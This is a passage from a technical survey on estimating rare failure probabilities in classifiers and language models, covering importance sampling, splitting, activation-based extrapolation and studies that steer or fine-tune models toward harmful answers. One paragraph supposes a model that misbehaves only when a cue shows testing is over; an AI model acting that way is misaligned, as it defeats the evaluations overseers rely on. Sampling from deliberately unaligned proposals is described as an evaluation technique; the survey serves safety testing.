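The random walks used by Webb and colleagues and in the 2021 test ignore the network's gradient. Near a flat boundary, only movement along the gradient brings an image closer to an error. With 784 pixels, a random step typically moves the image in that direction by only 1/√784, or about 4%, of the step's length. Both groups therefore suggested walks that follow the gradient, such as Langevin Monte Carlo, which shifts every random step along the gradient.

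*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) presents an estimator that uses gradients from back-propagation and describes it as highly efficient. Each gradient requires a backward pass as well as a forward one, so a gradient-guided walk saves computing time only if it needs less than about half as many steps as an unguided one. Computing gradients also requires access to the network's internals, whereas ordinary splitting needs only the network's scores.

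The 2021 splitting test used ImageNet photographs, which were too large for Tit and Furon's attack-guided importance sampling. Splitting has no importance weights that could become unequal as the input dimension grows, but its random walks still have to mix.

Every method in this section so far uses the classifier's margin, or a similar gap between scores, to rank samples that have not failed. Many systems have no such measure, so *SCARCE* (2026) learns the ranking function from data and then applies subset simulation to it, with jailbreaks of language models as a main example.

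## Estimating rare responses of a language model to random inputs

A language model that always writes the highest-scoring token works like a classifier with tens of thousands of classes. The scores, called logits, provide a margin, so the limit state function used for image classifiers also applies here. The inputs are harder to handle because text consists of discrete tokens. The smallest possible change to a text is to replace one token, whereas noise can change a pixel by any amount.

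Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton turned this case into a test problem in 2024, and the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes their work. They choose a target token t and a distribution f of prompts, and ask for

p = Pr[M(x) = t], with x drawn from f,

where M(x) is the model's highest-scoring next token after the prompt x. All the chance lies in the prompt and none in the decoding. The targets are ordinary tokens that stand in for harmful outputs.

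The tester knows the input distribution f exactly, because Wu and Hilton built it from independent tokens. One of their distributions produces random hexadecimal characters, another produces fragments of Python code that end in a colon, and a third produces unconnected English words.

Random token sequences have no useful standard normal space. A tester could assign each token a range of values of a standard normal variable, with the range's probability equal to the token's. But the order of tokens in a vocabulary is arbitrary, so neighbouring tokens would usually be unrelated, and the limit state function would jump erratically between them. The failure point closest to the origin would then depend on how the tokens were numbered.

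Wu and Hilton tested the methods on three small transformers (the usual type of language model) with one, two and four layers. For each model and each of eight distributions, they picked 256 targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured these reference probabilities by plain Monte Carlo with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) prompts, but gave each method only enough computation for about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs. In that many runs of plain Monte Carlo, even a target with probability 10⁻⁵ would appear less than once on average.

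### Searching for prompts

Two of the four methods are importance samplers. The simpler one, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), keeps the tokens independent but changes their probabilities. At position i, its proposal is

qᵢ(x) ∝ fᵢ(x) × exp(sᵢ(x)/T).

The score sᵢ(x) estimates how much token x at position i raises the target's logit. It is computed from the gradient of that logit, averaged over prompts drawn from the proposal. Because the scores and the proposal depend on each other, the method has to update them together. A low temperature T moves the proposal far towards high-scoring tokens, and a high one keeps it close to f.

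ITGIS can't represent combinations of tokens. Suppose the target's logit is high only when the last two hexadecimal characters of a prompt match. All 16 characters are then equally useful on average at each position, so the gradients don't shift the proposal towards any of them. A proposal that strongly favoured "a" in both positions would produce many matches, but it would rarely sample the other 15 matching pairs.

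Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole prompt instead. Its proposal is q(x) ∝ f(x) × exp(z(x)/T), where z(x) is the target's logit after prompt x. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so the method uses a random walk over prompts:

1. Pick a position in the current prompt at random.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how each possible replacement token would change the target's logit, and draw a replacement that favours high values.
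3. Run the model on the new prompt and accept or reject it by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which makes the walk's visits follow q.

The importance weights contain the average of exp(z/T) over real prompts, which the tester also has to estimate.

Every step takes a forward and a backward pass through the model. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues added a quick gradient test that discards poor replacements before the full run. On the one-layer model, this cut the running time by 16.4% at similar accuracy. On GPT-2, a larger model that OpenAI released in 2019, the estimates were far from the reference values with or without the test. Cao and colleagues suspect that the estimates were too low because the walk rarely reached any prompt that produced the target.

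### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods work even if none of the sampled prompts produces the target. They record the model's internal activations on random prompts, fit a distribution to those activations, and compute how often that distribution would produce the target.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) treats the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit as normally distributed. If the gap averages −12 with a standard deviation of 2.5, the estimate is Φ(−4.8), or 8 × 10⁻⁷. Engineers calculated reliability indices in nearly the same way before Hasofer and Lind. Wu and Hilton included GLD as a simple baseline.

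Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the last activation vector before the model computes its logits, which has 512 components in these models. It works as follows:

1. Collect n activation vectors and whiten them, which means shifting, rotating and rescaling them so that the components have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation.
2. Find the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output the target, and call its direction d.
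3. Split each activation into a part a along d and a remainder b.
4. Combine every a with every b, and report the share of the n² combinations that produce the target.

This turns 65,536 activations into 2³² synthetic ones, as many as the reference run used. The logits are linear in these activations, so for each b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval. The method can therefore count the sorted a values inside each interval instead of checking every synthetic activation individually.

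The vector in step 2 is a design point, with whitened activations in place of standard normal inputs. FORM would use its length, β, to estimate the probability as Φ(−β). QLD uses only its direction and bases the rest of the estimate on real activations, so it does not need them to be normal.

The method requires a and b to be independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose a is standard normal and b has a single component, which equals a or −a with equal probability. Then a and b are uncorrelated but always have the same magnitude. Both exceed 3 with a probability of 6.7 × 10⁻⁴, about 370 times the 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ that independence would imply. If a were large only when b was small, assuming independence would instead overestimate the probability that both are large.

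The Alignment Research Center's second condition is that a and b contribute roughly equally to the output. If each must take a value that occurs once in 3,000 prompts, a sample of 65,536 contains about 20 suitable values of each, which is enough to estimate a probability near 10⁻⁷ by combining them. If a alone has to produce the output, the sample probably contains no suitable value of a, and the synthetic combinations do not help.

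In Wu and Hilton's comparison, both importance samplers, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD. GLD was barely better than giving the same well-chosen number for every target. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, which Wu and Hilton attribute to interactions between tokens mattering more in larger models.

This ranking depends on an adjustment that a tester could not make in practice. The importance samplers often returned zero, which would have given an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first passed every estimate x through a curve, axᶜ + b, fitted using the reference probabilities of other targets. The curve turns an estimate of zero into b, a reasonable guess, which greatly reduces the loss for a method that returned zero.

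### Why avoid the search

Wu and Hilton still preferred the extrapolation methods, because a search can be hopeless even when the probability is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but anyone can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. A model that behaves badly only when its input contains a cue that testing is over could pose a similar problem. The tester could define a distribution broad enough to give every possible prompt some probability, but might never find the cue. The kind of splitting Webb and colleagues used would not help, since it also has to reach actual failures.

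The second reason is that a developer could train the model to lower the estimated probability of a failure. With importance sampling, this means finding bad prompts and training on them, which developers already do and call adversarial training. An estimate from activations needs no bad prompt, so training against it might reduce failures that adversarial training misses. QLD and GLD also need only samples of prompts, not a formula for f, so they could run on natural text without changes.

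### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, run subset simulation on activations instead of prompts. Their method, GA-AMLS, also starts from 65,536 recorded and whitened activations. It then treats their 512 components as independent and fits each with a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution.

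The method uses the target's margin as its progress score. At each level, it keeps the 40% of its 2,000 activations with the highest margins, copies them at random until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy through 900 steps of a random walk that follows the fitted distribution.

The walk follows the gradient of the fitted distribution, not of the margin. This gradient keeps the samples close to ordinary activations, while the rising levels push them towards the target.

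GA-AMLS needs about 23 levels and 41 million evaluations to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹. Each evaluation involves only the model's last step, but GA-AMLS takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD and three to seven times as long as the importance samplers. Parulekar and Liu's operation counts imply that the 2³² reference runs require about 500 times as much computation as one GA-AMLS estimate. But those runs measure every token in the vocabulary at once, so plain Monte Carlo would require less computation for more than about 500 target tokens.

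The estimate is a probability under the fitted distribution, so it is accurate only if real activations have the same tails as that distribution. Parulekar and Liu tested this with 12 hard targets on the two-layer model and hexadecimal prompts, counting the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low.

| Fitted distribution | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
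| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom (the default) | 8% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Normal | 92% |

With 12 targets, 8% is a single target, so the first two rows hardly differ. The difference between the first and last rows is real, and it shows what the methods lose without a true standard normal space. Engineers transform their inputs to be normal by construction. Whitened activations also have mean 0 and variance 1, but assuming that they are normal ruined 11 of 12 estimates.

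Repeating the run does not reveal this kind of error. Five runs on the same target usually agreed to within about 25%, while the error varied between targets by a factor of 5 in the best setting and more than 1,000 in the worst (one standard deviation in each case). The walks also mixed well, which again suggests that the fitted distribution caused the error. In addition, an activation found by the walk may not correspond to any prompt. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified limits.

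### How the loss decides the winner

Comparing estimators across four orders of magnitude requires a rule for how bad each error is. Let p be the true probability and p̂ the estimate. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

in which underestimates cost much more than overestimates. Squared log error, (log₁₀ p̂ − log₁₀ p)², treats the two alike. Both are infinite when p̂ is zero.

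Parulekar and Liu's own loss stays finite. It is the integral

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂,

multiplied by p^(α−2) so that the same relative error costs about the same at every probability. The small number ε limits the loss for an estimate of zero, and α sets the balance between the two kinds of error. If ε is negligible, α = 2 gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss, and at α = 1.5 an estimate m times too low costs the same as one m times too high, namely 2(√m + 1/√m − 2).

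| Error factor | Itakura–Saito, too low | Itakura–Saito, too high | Squared log error | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 94 | 3.6 | 4 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 992 | 5.9 | 9 | 59 |

Parulekar and Liu scored all four estimators on Wu and Hilton's benchmark without the fitted curve. The table gives the estimators' average losses over the eight distributions.

| Loss | Layers | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
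|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 | 1 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| α = 1.5 | 2 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| α = 1.5 | 4 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| α = 2 | 1 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| α = 2 | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
| α = 2 | 4 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 860 | 4,500 |

The importance samplers performed best in 2024 but now rank last in every row, probably because of two changes. Without the fitted curve, their many estimates of zero count in full. Parulekar and Liu also improved QLD by fixing an error that made its published code reject some valid points in the search for the shortest vector. The size of the importance samplers' losses means little, because it depends on ε. With the ε used for α = 1.5, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵.

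Whether QLD or GA-AMLS scores better depends on α. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. GA-AMLS's estimates are closer to the true values on average but sometimes far too low, and at α = 2 a few of these low estimates dominate its score. Even its best average, 17, is what a method would score if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 110. The two methods nearly tie on the two-layer model only because of the hexadecimal prompts. Without them, GA-AMLS averages 19 and QLD 52.

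Error in the reference values limits how far these comparisons can be trusted. A target with a probability of 10⁻⁹ produces only about four hits in 2³² runs, so its reference value has a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the targets with the fewest hits, GA-AMLS lost part of its lead at α = 1.5, but it kept a clear lead among targets with 50 to 200 hits (probabilities of about 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁸). For probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, QLD was better on the two larger models.

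Overestimating is the safer error when a missed failure would do much more harm than a false alarm. Parulekar and Liu suggest an α between 3 and 6 and extra weight on the rarest events for an audit of catastrophic risks, and an α of 1.5 for a neutral comparison of methods. But users can't rely on QLD to overestimate. At α = 2, an estimate a billion times too high has a loss of only about 20, so QLD's average loss of 2,000 on the two-layer model must come from severe underestimates. Deep-PrAE's upper bound, by contrast, holds whenever its assumption of monotone failure is true.

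The choice of loss also affects what an uncertain tester should report. Suppose the true probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁵. Reporting the average, 5 × 10⁻⁶, minimizes the expected Itakura–Saito loss and also gives the right expected number of failures. Under squared log error, the best report is 10⁻⁷, fifty times lower. Parulekar and Liu count it as an advantage that their loss is "proper", meaning that it rewards honestly reporting the average, but this is true only of the integral without the factor p^(α−2). That factor depends on the unknown p, and at α = 1.5 it brings the best report in this example back to 10⁻⁷.

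### Estimation without samples

QLD and GA-AMLS run the model on thousands of prompts to learn how its activations are distributed. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) instead compute this distribution from the weights alone. They do this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks of fully connected layers, with random weights and standard normal inputs.

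The method describes the activations of each layer by their cumulants. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and the third and higher ones are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations depart from one. The simplest useful version tracks only means and covariances:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0 and variance 1 and are independent.
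2. Multiply by the layer's weights W. The means μ become Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, both exactly.
3. Pass through the ReLU units, treating each one's input as normal. With mean m and standard deviation s, the average output is mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s), and similar formulas give the variances and approximate covariances.
4. Repeat for every layer.

The normal approximation works because each unit in a wide random network adds up many weakly related numbers. Tracking cumulants up to order K makes the mean squared error shrink in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed depth, polynomial activation functions and a small enough error, the best version of their method needs about 1/n as much computation as plain Monte Carlo.

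They also tested it on rare events, by estimating how often an output unit of a four-layer network of width 256 exceeds 3. The version with third-order cumulants used about as much computation as 5,695 plain samples. Its relative error was below 30% for probabilities around 2 × 10⁻⁶, a hundred times lower than could be detected with that many samples. It was more accurate than every alternative down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, below which no method did much better than an estimate of zero. One alternative resembled GLD, and most of its error came from ignoring the third cumulants. This fits Parulekar and Liu's finding that normal tails are a poor model of activations.

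The method's advantage over plain sampling shrinks as the network gets deeper. It was about 1,000 times more efficient with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times with four. With eight, the version that tracks fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations, and the current code's speedup in running time is smaller.

The researchers hope eventually to use these calculated probabilities to train networks. Ordinary training may never draw a rare, disastrous input, so the network learns nothing from it, but a calculated probability could guide training without any example. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the basic algorithm dates from 2022, and the researchers found the details that made it accurate by trying to beat random sampling. A talk on the project, *Low probability estimation*, presents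 the conjecture behind this aim, which is that a method that uses the network's structure should estimate anything at least as well as random sampling can.

Trained networks are much harder, because training puts structure into the weights that a calculation for random weights leaves out. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained networks with two layers. But the center's *AlgZoo* presents trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters and states that merely matching random sampling on one with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough.

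## Estimating rare outputs of a language model for a fixed prompt

When the prompt is fixed, the only randomness comes from sampling the model's tokens. The failure probability is the total probability of the answers that the judge classifies as failures.

Reliability methods suit this case unusually well because the tester knows the sampling distribution exactly. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which the tester can get by running the model once over the text. Structural engineers, by contrast, must estimate the distribution of wind loads from records. A second language model with the same vocabulary can serve as the proposal distribution, because the tester can compute its probabilities exactly too. An estimate holds only for the decoding settings used, such as the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is.

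### What a single answer can hide

Angell and colleagues measured how many failures a test with one answer per prompt misses. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and added no jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). Each of five safety-trained models first answered every request once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The researchers then sampled 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, for a total of 3.13 million answers per model.

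| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Every model except the smallest gave harmful greedy answers to at most five requests. The number of samples can change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B fails on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request it fails on more.

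The last column counts a request if at least one of its 10,000 answers is judged harmful, so it includes requests with very small failure probabilities and perhaps some mistakes by the judge. It also tends to miss rarer failures, because a request with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ has only about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. Measuring such small probabilities for individual requests requires a faster method.

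### How importance weights grow along an answer

Importance sampling is the obvious method to try, but long answers make it difficult. The importance weight of an answer is the product of one ratio per token, the token's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal, so small differences accumulate. Suppose the proposal typically changes a token's probability by about 10%, so that each token adds to the log-weight a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. If these amounts are independent, the log-weight of an answer with L tokens has variance s² = 0.01 × L. The formula exp(−s²) from the section on importance sampling then gives the fraction of samples that are useful.

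| Tokens in the answer | Variance of the log-weight | Useful samples in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 61,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 37,000 |
| 500 | 5 | 670 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4 × 10⁻³⁹ |

Only the tokens that the model generates count. A long prompt adds no factors to the weight, because both models receive the same prompt.

The proposal does have to differ from the original model, or failures would stay rare. The ideal proposal would write only failing answers, all with equal weights. For a real proposal, let r be the share of its answers that fail and u the useful fraction among those failing answers. For a relative error of ε, the tester needs about

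N = 1/(ε² × r × u)

samples. Take a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. If a tenth of the proposal's answers fail and a tenth of those are useful, a relative error of 10% takes 10,000 samples, compared with 10⁸ for plain Monte Carlo. Pushing the proposal harder raises r but usually lowers u.

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Angell and colleagues build their proposal with activation steering. They shift the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often, and a strength setting controls the size of the shift. They then bring the steered model closer to the original in two ways.

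The first is to mix the two models' probabilities at every token. The proposal can then produce every answer that the original can, but if the original contributes a share α at each token, the weight of an answer with T tokens can be as large as (1/α)ᵀ. Defensive sampling instead mixes their probabilities for whole answers, which limits the weight to 1/α however long the answer is.

The second is to let the steered model write only the first few tokens and the original model write the rest. After the switch, every ratio is 1, so the weight stops changing. This should work well for refusals, which usually show in the opening words of an answer.

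The researchers choose the strength, the mixing share and the switching point with a version of the cross-entropy method. They draw answers with random settings and use the judge to identify the harmful ones. They then calculate how probable each combination of settings would make those harmful answers, counting each answer by its importance weight, and use the best combination as the proposal. Comparing combinations requires no new sampling, but some of the answers already drawn must be harmful. The researchers choose the settings on a tenth of the requests and use the resulting proposal for all 313.

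With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with reference values from 10,000 plain Monte Carlo samples. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴. At that probability, 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

The method also worked for failures unrelated to refusals. The researchers asked two models 20 harmless but leading questions for each of two faults, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and hallucination (inventing facts). Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer fault.

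These checks don't extend far below 10⁻⁴, because the reference values are too rough. At 10⁻⁴, a reference run of 10,000 answers contains one harmful answer on average. Even ten harmful answers in such a run are compatible with any probability between about 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.8 × 10⁻³. The comparison also leaves out every request whose reference run contained no harmful answer.

The method does return much smaller values, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on one request. An estimate that low means every harmful answer drawn from the proposal was extremely improbable under the original model. Phi-4 might be more likely to give other harmful answers that the steered model rarely produces, in which case the estimate would be far too low, as in the two-region example. Errors in such small estimates matter because Angell and colleagues use their estimates to study reworded requests and to predict the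 risk on unseen ones.

### Training a proposal for one rare event

A steered model has only a few settings to adjust. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues instead train a separate proposal for each event, by changing the model's weights:

1. Start with a copy of the original model and draw 128 answers from it.
2. Compute a search signal for these answers, which is higher when the failure is more likely.
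3. Compute a penalty for departing from the original model. At every token, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token distributions.
4. Adjust the copy's weights to raise the signal minus λ times the penalty.
5. Raise λ if the importance weights have become too unequal, and lower it otherwise.
6. Repeat with new answers. After 300 rounds, stop training and draw fresh answers for the estimate.

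The search signal is separate from the definition of failure. In the main test, an answer counts as a failure if a chosen token appears anywhere in it. If the token never appears, this yes-or-no rule gives training no signal. The search signal is instead the log-probability that the proposal gives the token at each step, averaged over the answer. It can be computed even when the token isn't drawn, so every answer shows which changes to the weights would help. The final estimate uses only the yes-or-no rule and the exact importance weights, so a poor search signal makes the estimator less precise but doesn't bias it.

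The signal can safely be broader than the failure. If the failure is that an agent gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command alone. Some of the proposal's samples would then be attempts without the permissions, which the yes-or-no rule would discard. A signal that is too narrow does more harm because the proposal neglects some kinds of failure, with the same result as in the two-region example. In a preliminary check, the researchers trained a proposal on one token, then changed the definition of failure. The error grew whether the new definition was broader or narrower than the signal.

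The penalty has a similar limitation. The variance of the estimate depends mostly on failing answers to which the proposal gives too little probability, but a batch drawn from the proposal seldom contains them. The researchers therefore penalize the proposal for concentrating too much on the answers it does draw, which they can measure well from a batch. This slows the collapse onto a few easy failures, but it cannot recover a kind of failure that the signal does not capture.

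Checking estimates as low as 10⁻⁹ requires an accurate reference value. Plain counting would need about 10¹¹ answers for a 10% error, so Yang and colleagues used the model's own probabilities instead. For each ordinary answer, they added up the probability of the target token at each step until the token first appeared or the answer ended. On average, this sum equals the probability that the token appears, and even answers without the token contribute to the estimate. With about a million answers, the reference had a relative error of around 1% even for the rarest events.

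They measure error as the factor by which an estimate differs from the reference, and report the factor that 95% of repeated estimates stay within. Mean squared error would be misleading because it often depends on a few huge overestimates that a few hundred repetitions can miss. It also penalizes severe underestimates only lightly, since even an estimate of zero has a relative error of only 100%.

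The table gives the number of answers needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten, averaged over ten tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. GPT-2 Small has about 120 million parameters and Gemma-2 about 2.6 billion.

| Model and answer length | Plain sampling | Trained proposal | Saving in computing time, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
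| GPT-2 Small, 30 tokens | 77 million | 255 | 1,660 times |
| GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 135 million | 1,445 | about 2,400 times |

The last saving follows from the reported running times per answer. On GPT-2 Small, the average saving for these tokens stayed above 800 at every accuracy the researchers plotted, and the strictest was a factor of about three. For all the tokens they tested with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, on both models, the median saving was 5,670 at the factor-of-ten standard.

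Accuracy within a factor of ten is a loose standard. Plain sampling meets it with enough samples to produce three failures on average, and a proposal that misses up to 90% of the failure probability can still meet it. The result therefore shows that the method gives the right order of magnitude, which is useful for a risk of 10⁻⁸.

How much computing a trained proposal saves depends heavily on the kind of event. Training a proposal for ten-token answers took 213 seconds on one GPU, enough time for plain sampling to draw about 46,000 answers. When the failure was "the", "was" and "and" appearing in that order, which had a probability of 2.6 × 10⁻³, the trained proposal needed 12 times fewer samples than plain sampling but about 60 times more computing. For three-word events like this, training began to reduce the total computing at a probability somewhere between 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. For the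 rarest event of this type, with a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, the trained proposal used 35 times less computing, including training. When the three words could appear in any order, the largest reduction was 11-fold, because the proposal had to cover every ordering.

A single token is close to the best possible case for the method because the search signal is almost the failure itself. Most harmful answers have no such ready-made signal. For single tokens, the reference calculation is also a better estimator than the trained proposal. Judging by its reported error, it would estimate the probability of the rarest GPT-2 token to within about 10%, using about 6,000 ordinary answers and no training. Yang and colleagues deliberately withheld it from the methods they compared because most failures have no such shortcut.

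They also trained more restricted proposals, including one that adds a fixed vector to the activations, much as steering does. These lost more of their advantage as the required accuracy increased. Searching for the vector with a cross-entropy method instead of gradients gave no measurable saving at 50 tokens. Angell and colleagues' steering might therefore also have trouble with failures much rarer than the ones they could check.

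### Splitting partial answers

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid a proposal altogether. Every token in their method comes from the original model. They adapted a splitting method that researchers introduced in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other, and it works like the particle splitting of the 1950s:

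1. Start N empty answers, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the original model extend every answer by a few tokens.
3. Sort the partial answers into groups, using some signal of how likely each one is to end in failure.
4. Decide how many partial answers each group should have, for example the same number for every group. Fill each group by drawing from its current members with probabilities proportional to their weights, and divide the group's total weight equally among the new members.
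5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the answers are complete. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that fail.

Promising groups with few members gain more, each with a smaller weight, while crowded, unpromising groups lose members and the remaining ones get larger weights.

The estimate is unbiased whatever signal guides the sorting. Let h be the true probability that a partial answer will end in failure if the original model completes it. The proof uses the sum, over all partial answers, of each one's weight times its h. At the start every h equals p and the weights add up to 1, so the sum is p. At the end h is 1 for answers that fail and 0 for the others, so the sum is the estimate. We therefore only need to show that no step changes the sum on average.

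Extending the partial answers doesn't change the expected sum of weight times h, because the h of a partial answer is by definition the average of h over its possible next tokens. Redrawing a group doesn't change it either. Suppose a group has two partial answers, one with weight 0.02 and h = 10⁻⁵, the other with weight 0.01 and h = 10⁻³. Together they contribute 1.02 × 10⁻⁵ to the sum. Redrawing replaces them with six copies, each with weight 0.005. Each copy is the first answer with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, so its average h is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. The expected contribution is 6 × 0.005 × 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is also 1.02 × 10⁻⁵. The same calculation works for any group, so the expected sum doesn't depend on the signal, which only determines which answers are grouped together.

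The weights also add up to 1 at every stage, so the estimate can never exceed 1. Importance sampling has no such limit.

A bad signal can still make the estimate very imprecise. Ideally, all members of a group would have the same h, but h is unknown. The failure score of the text written so far carries little information early on, because an answer that will turn toxic may begin like any other. Liu and colleagues therefore sort early partial answers by the similarity of the model's internal activations and switch to the failure score later.

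The test used TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and a classifier that scores toxicity. For one prompt, the estimated probability of a toxic story was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, based on about a million plain samples. Each method then produced repeated estimates, using 14,336 samples per estimate. A value below 1 in the last column means the method needs more samples than plain sampling. For the last two rows, this value is calculated from the reported spread.

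| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one run | Sample saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting, activations then score (best version) | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |
| Splitting, score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
| Splitting, random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |
| Steered proposal (Angell and colleagues' method) | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 |
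| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 |

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo is an older method that learns which partial answers are worth continuing.

Splitting thus gave at best about a twofold saving, and the error in a single run's estimate was typically larger than the true value. The researchers tried several activation layers and switching points, so the best version's advantage may be partly luck. With random groups, splitting was still unbiased but more than five times worse than plain sampling. Splitting was better at finding failures, and its best version found at least one toxic story in about 97% of runs, while a plain sampling run of the same size would find one about 16% of the time.

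The steered proposal did much worse here than in Angell and colleagues' tests. A story model has no refusals to switch off, which may explain some of the difference. The standard deviations are also uncertain, because they come from only about 40 runs and a single large weight can change them a lot.

Yang and colleagues got a similar result with a version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo that scored partial answers by looking two tokens ahead. On ten single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, it was slightly less efficient than plain sampling. Repeatedly copying partial answers left only a few distinct openings among the answers.

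Liu and colleagues also tested larger models on StrongREJECT requests. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B from five runs of 1,024 samples each. The last two columns give the spread of a single run as a share of the reference probability. For plain sampling, this spread follows from the error formula in the first section.

| Category | Reference probability | Spread, splitting | Spread, plain sampling |
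|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6 × 10⁻² | 20% | 19% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8 × 10⁻² | 20% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 27% | 62% |

Splitting came closer to the reference values than the steered proposal and twisted sequential Monte Carlo did. But it improved on plain sampling only in the third category, where failures are rarest. Plain sampling is enough when failures occur once in 40 answers.

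Splitting also lets a tester change the definition of failure and reuse the same answers. The estimate stays unbiased because the weighted answers represent the original model's whole distribution. Liu and colleagues tried this by lowering the toxicity threshold, which raised the failure probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The splitting estimates were off by 1% to 14%. The estimate from the steered proposal's old samples was 58% too low, because they had tuned that proposal to the stricter definition and it seldom produced mildly toxic stories.

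### A random walk over whole answers

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use Markov chain Monte Carlo on complete answers. They want answers with a high score s, so they give each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(λs). The bias strength λ sets how strongly the walk favours high scores. From the current answer, each step does the following:

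1. Cut the answer at a random position.
2. Let the model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new answer with probability min(1, exp(λ(s_new − s_old))). Otherwise, keep the old one.

The model's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule because the model generates the new ending. The tester therefore needs only the generated text and its score, not the model's weights or token probabilities.

One value of λ covers only part of the range of scores, so the researchers run the walk at ten increasing values. Neighbouring runs produce some of the same scores. The researchers use these overlaps to work out how strongly each run distorts the original distribution, then combine all the samples into one estimate, using a technique from computational chemistry called the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio. The overlapping runs play much the same role as the levels of subset simulation.

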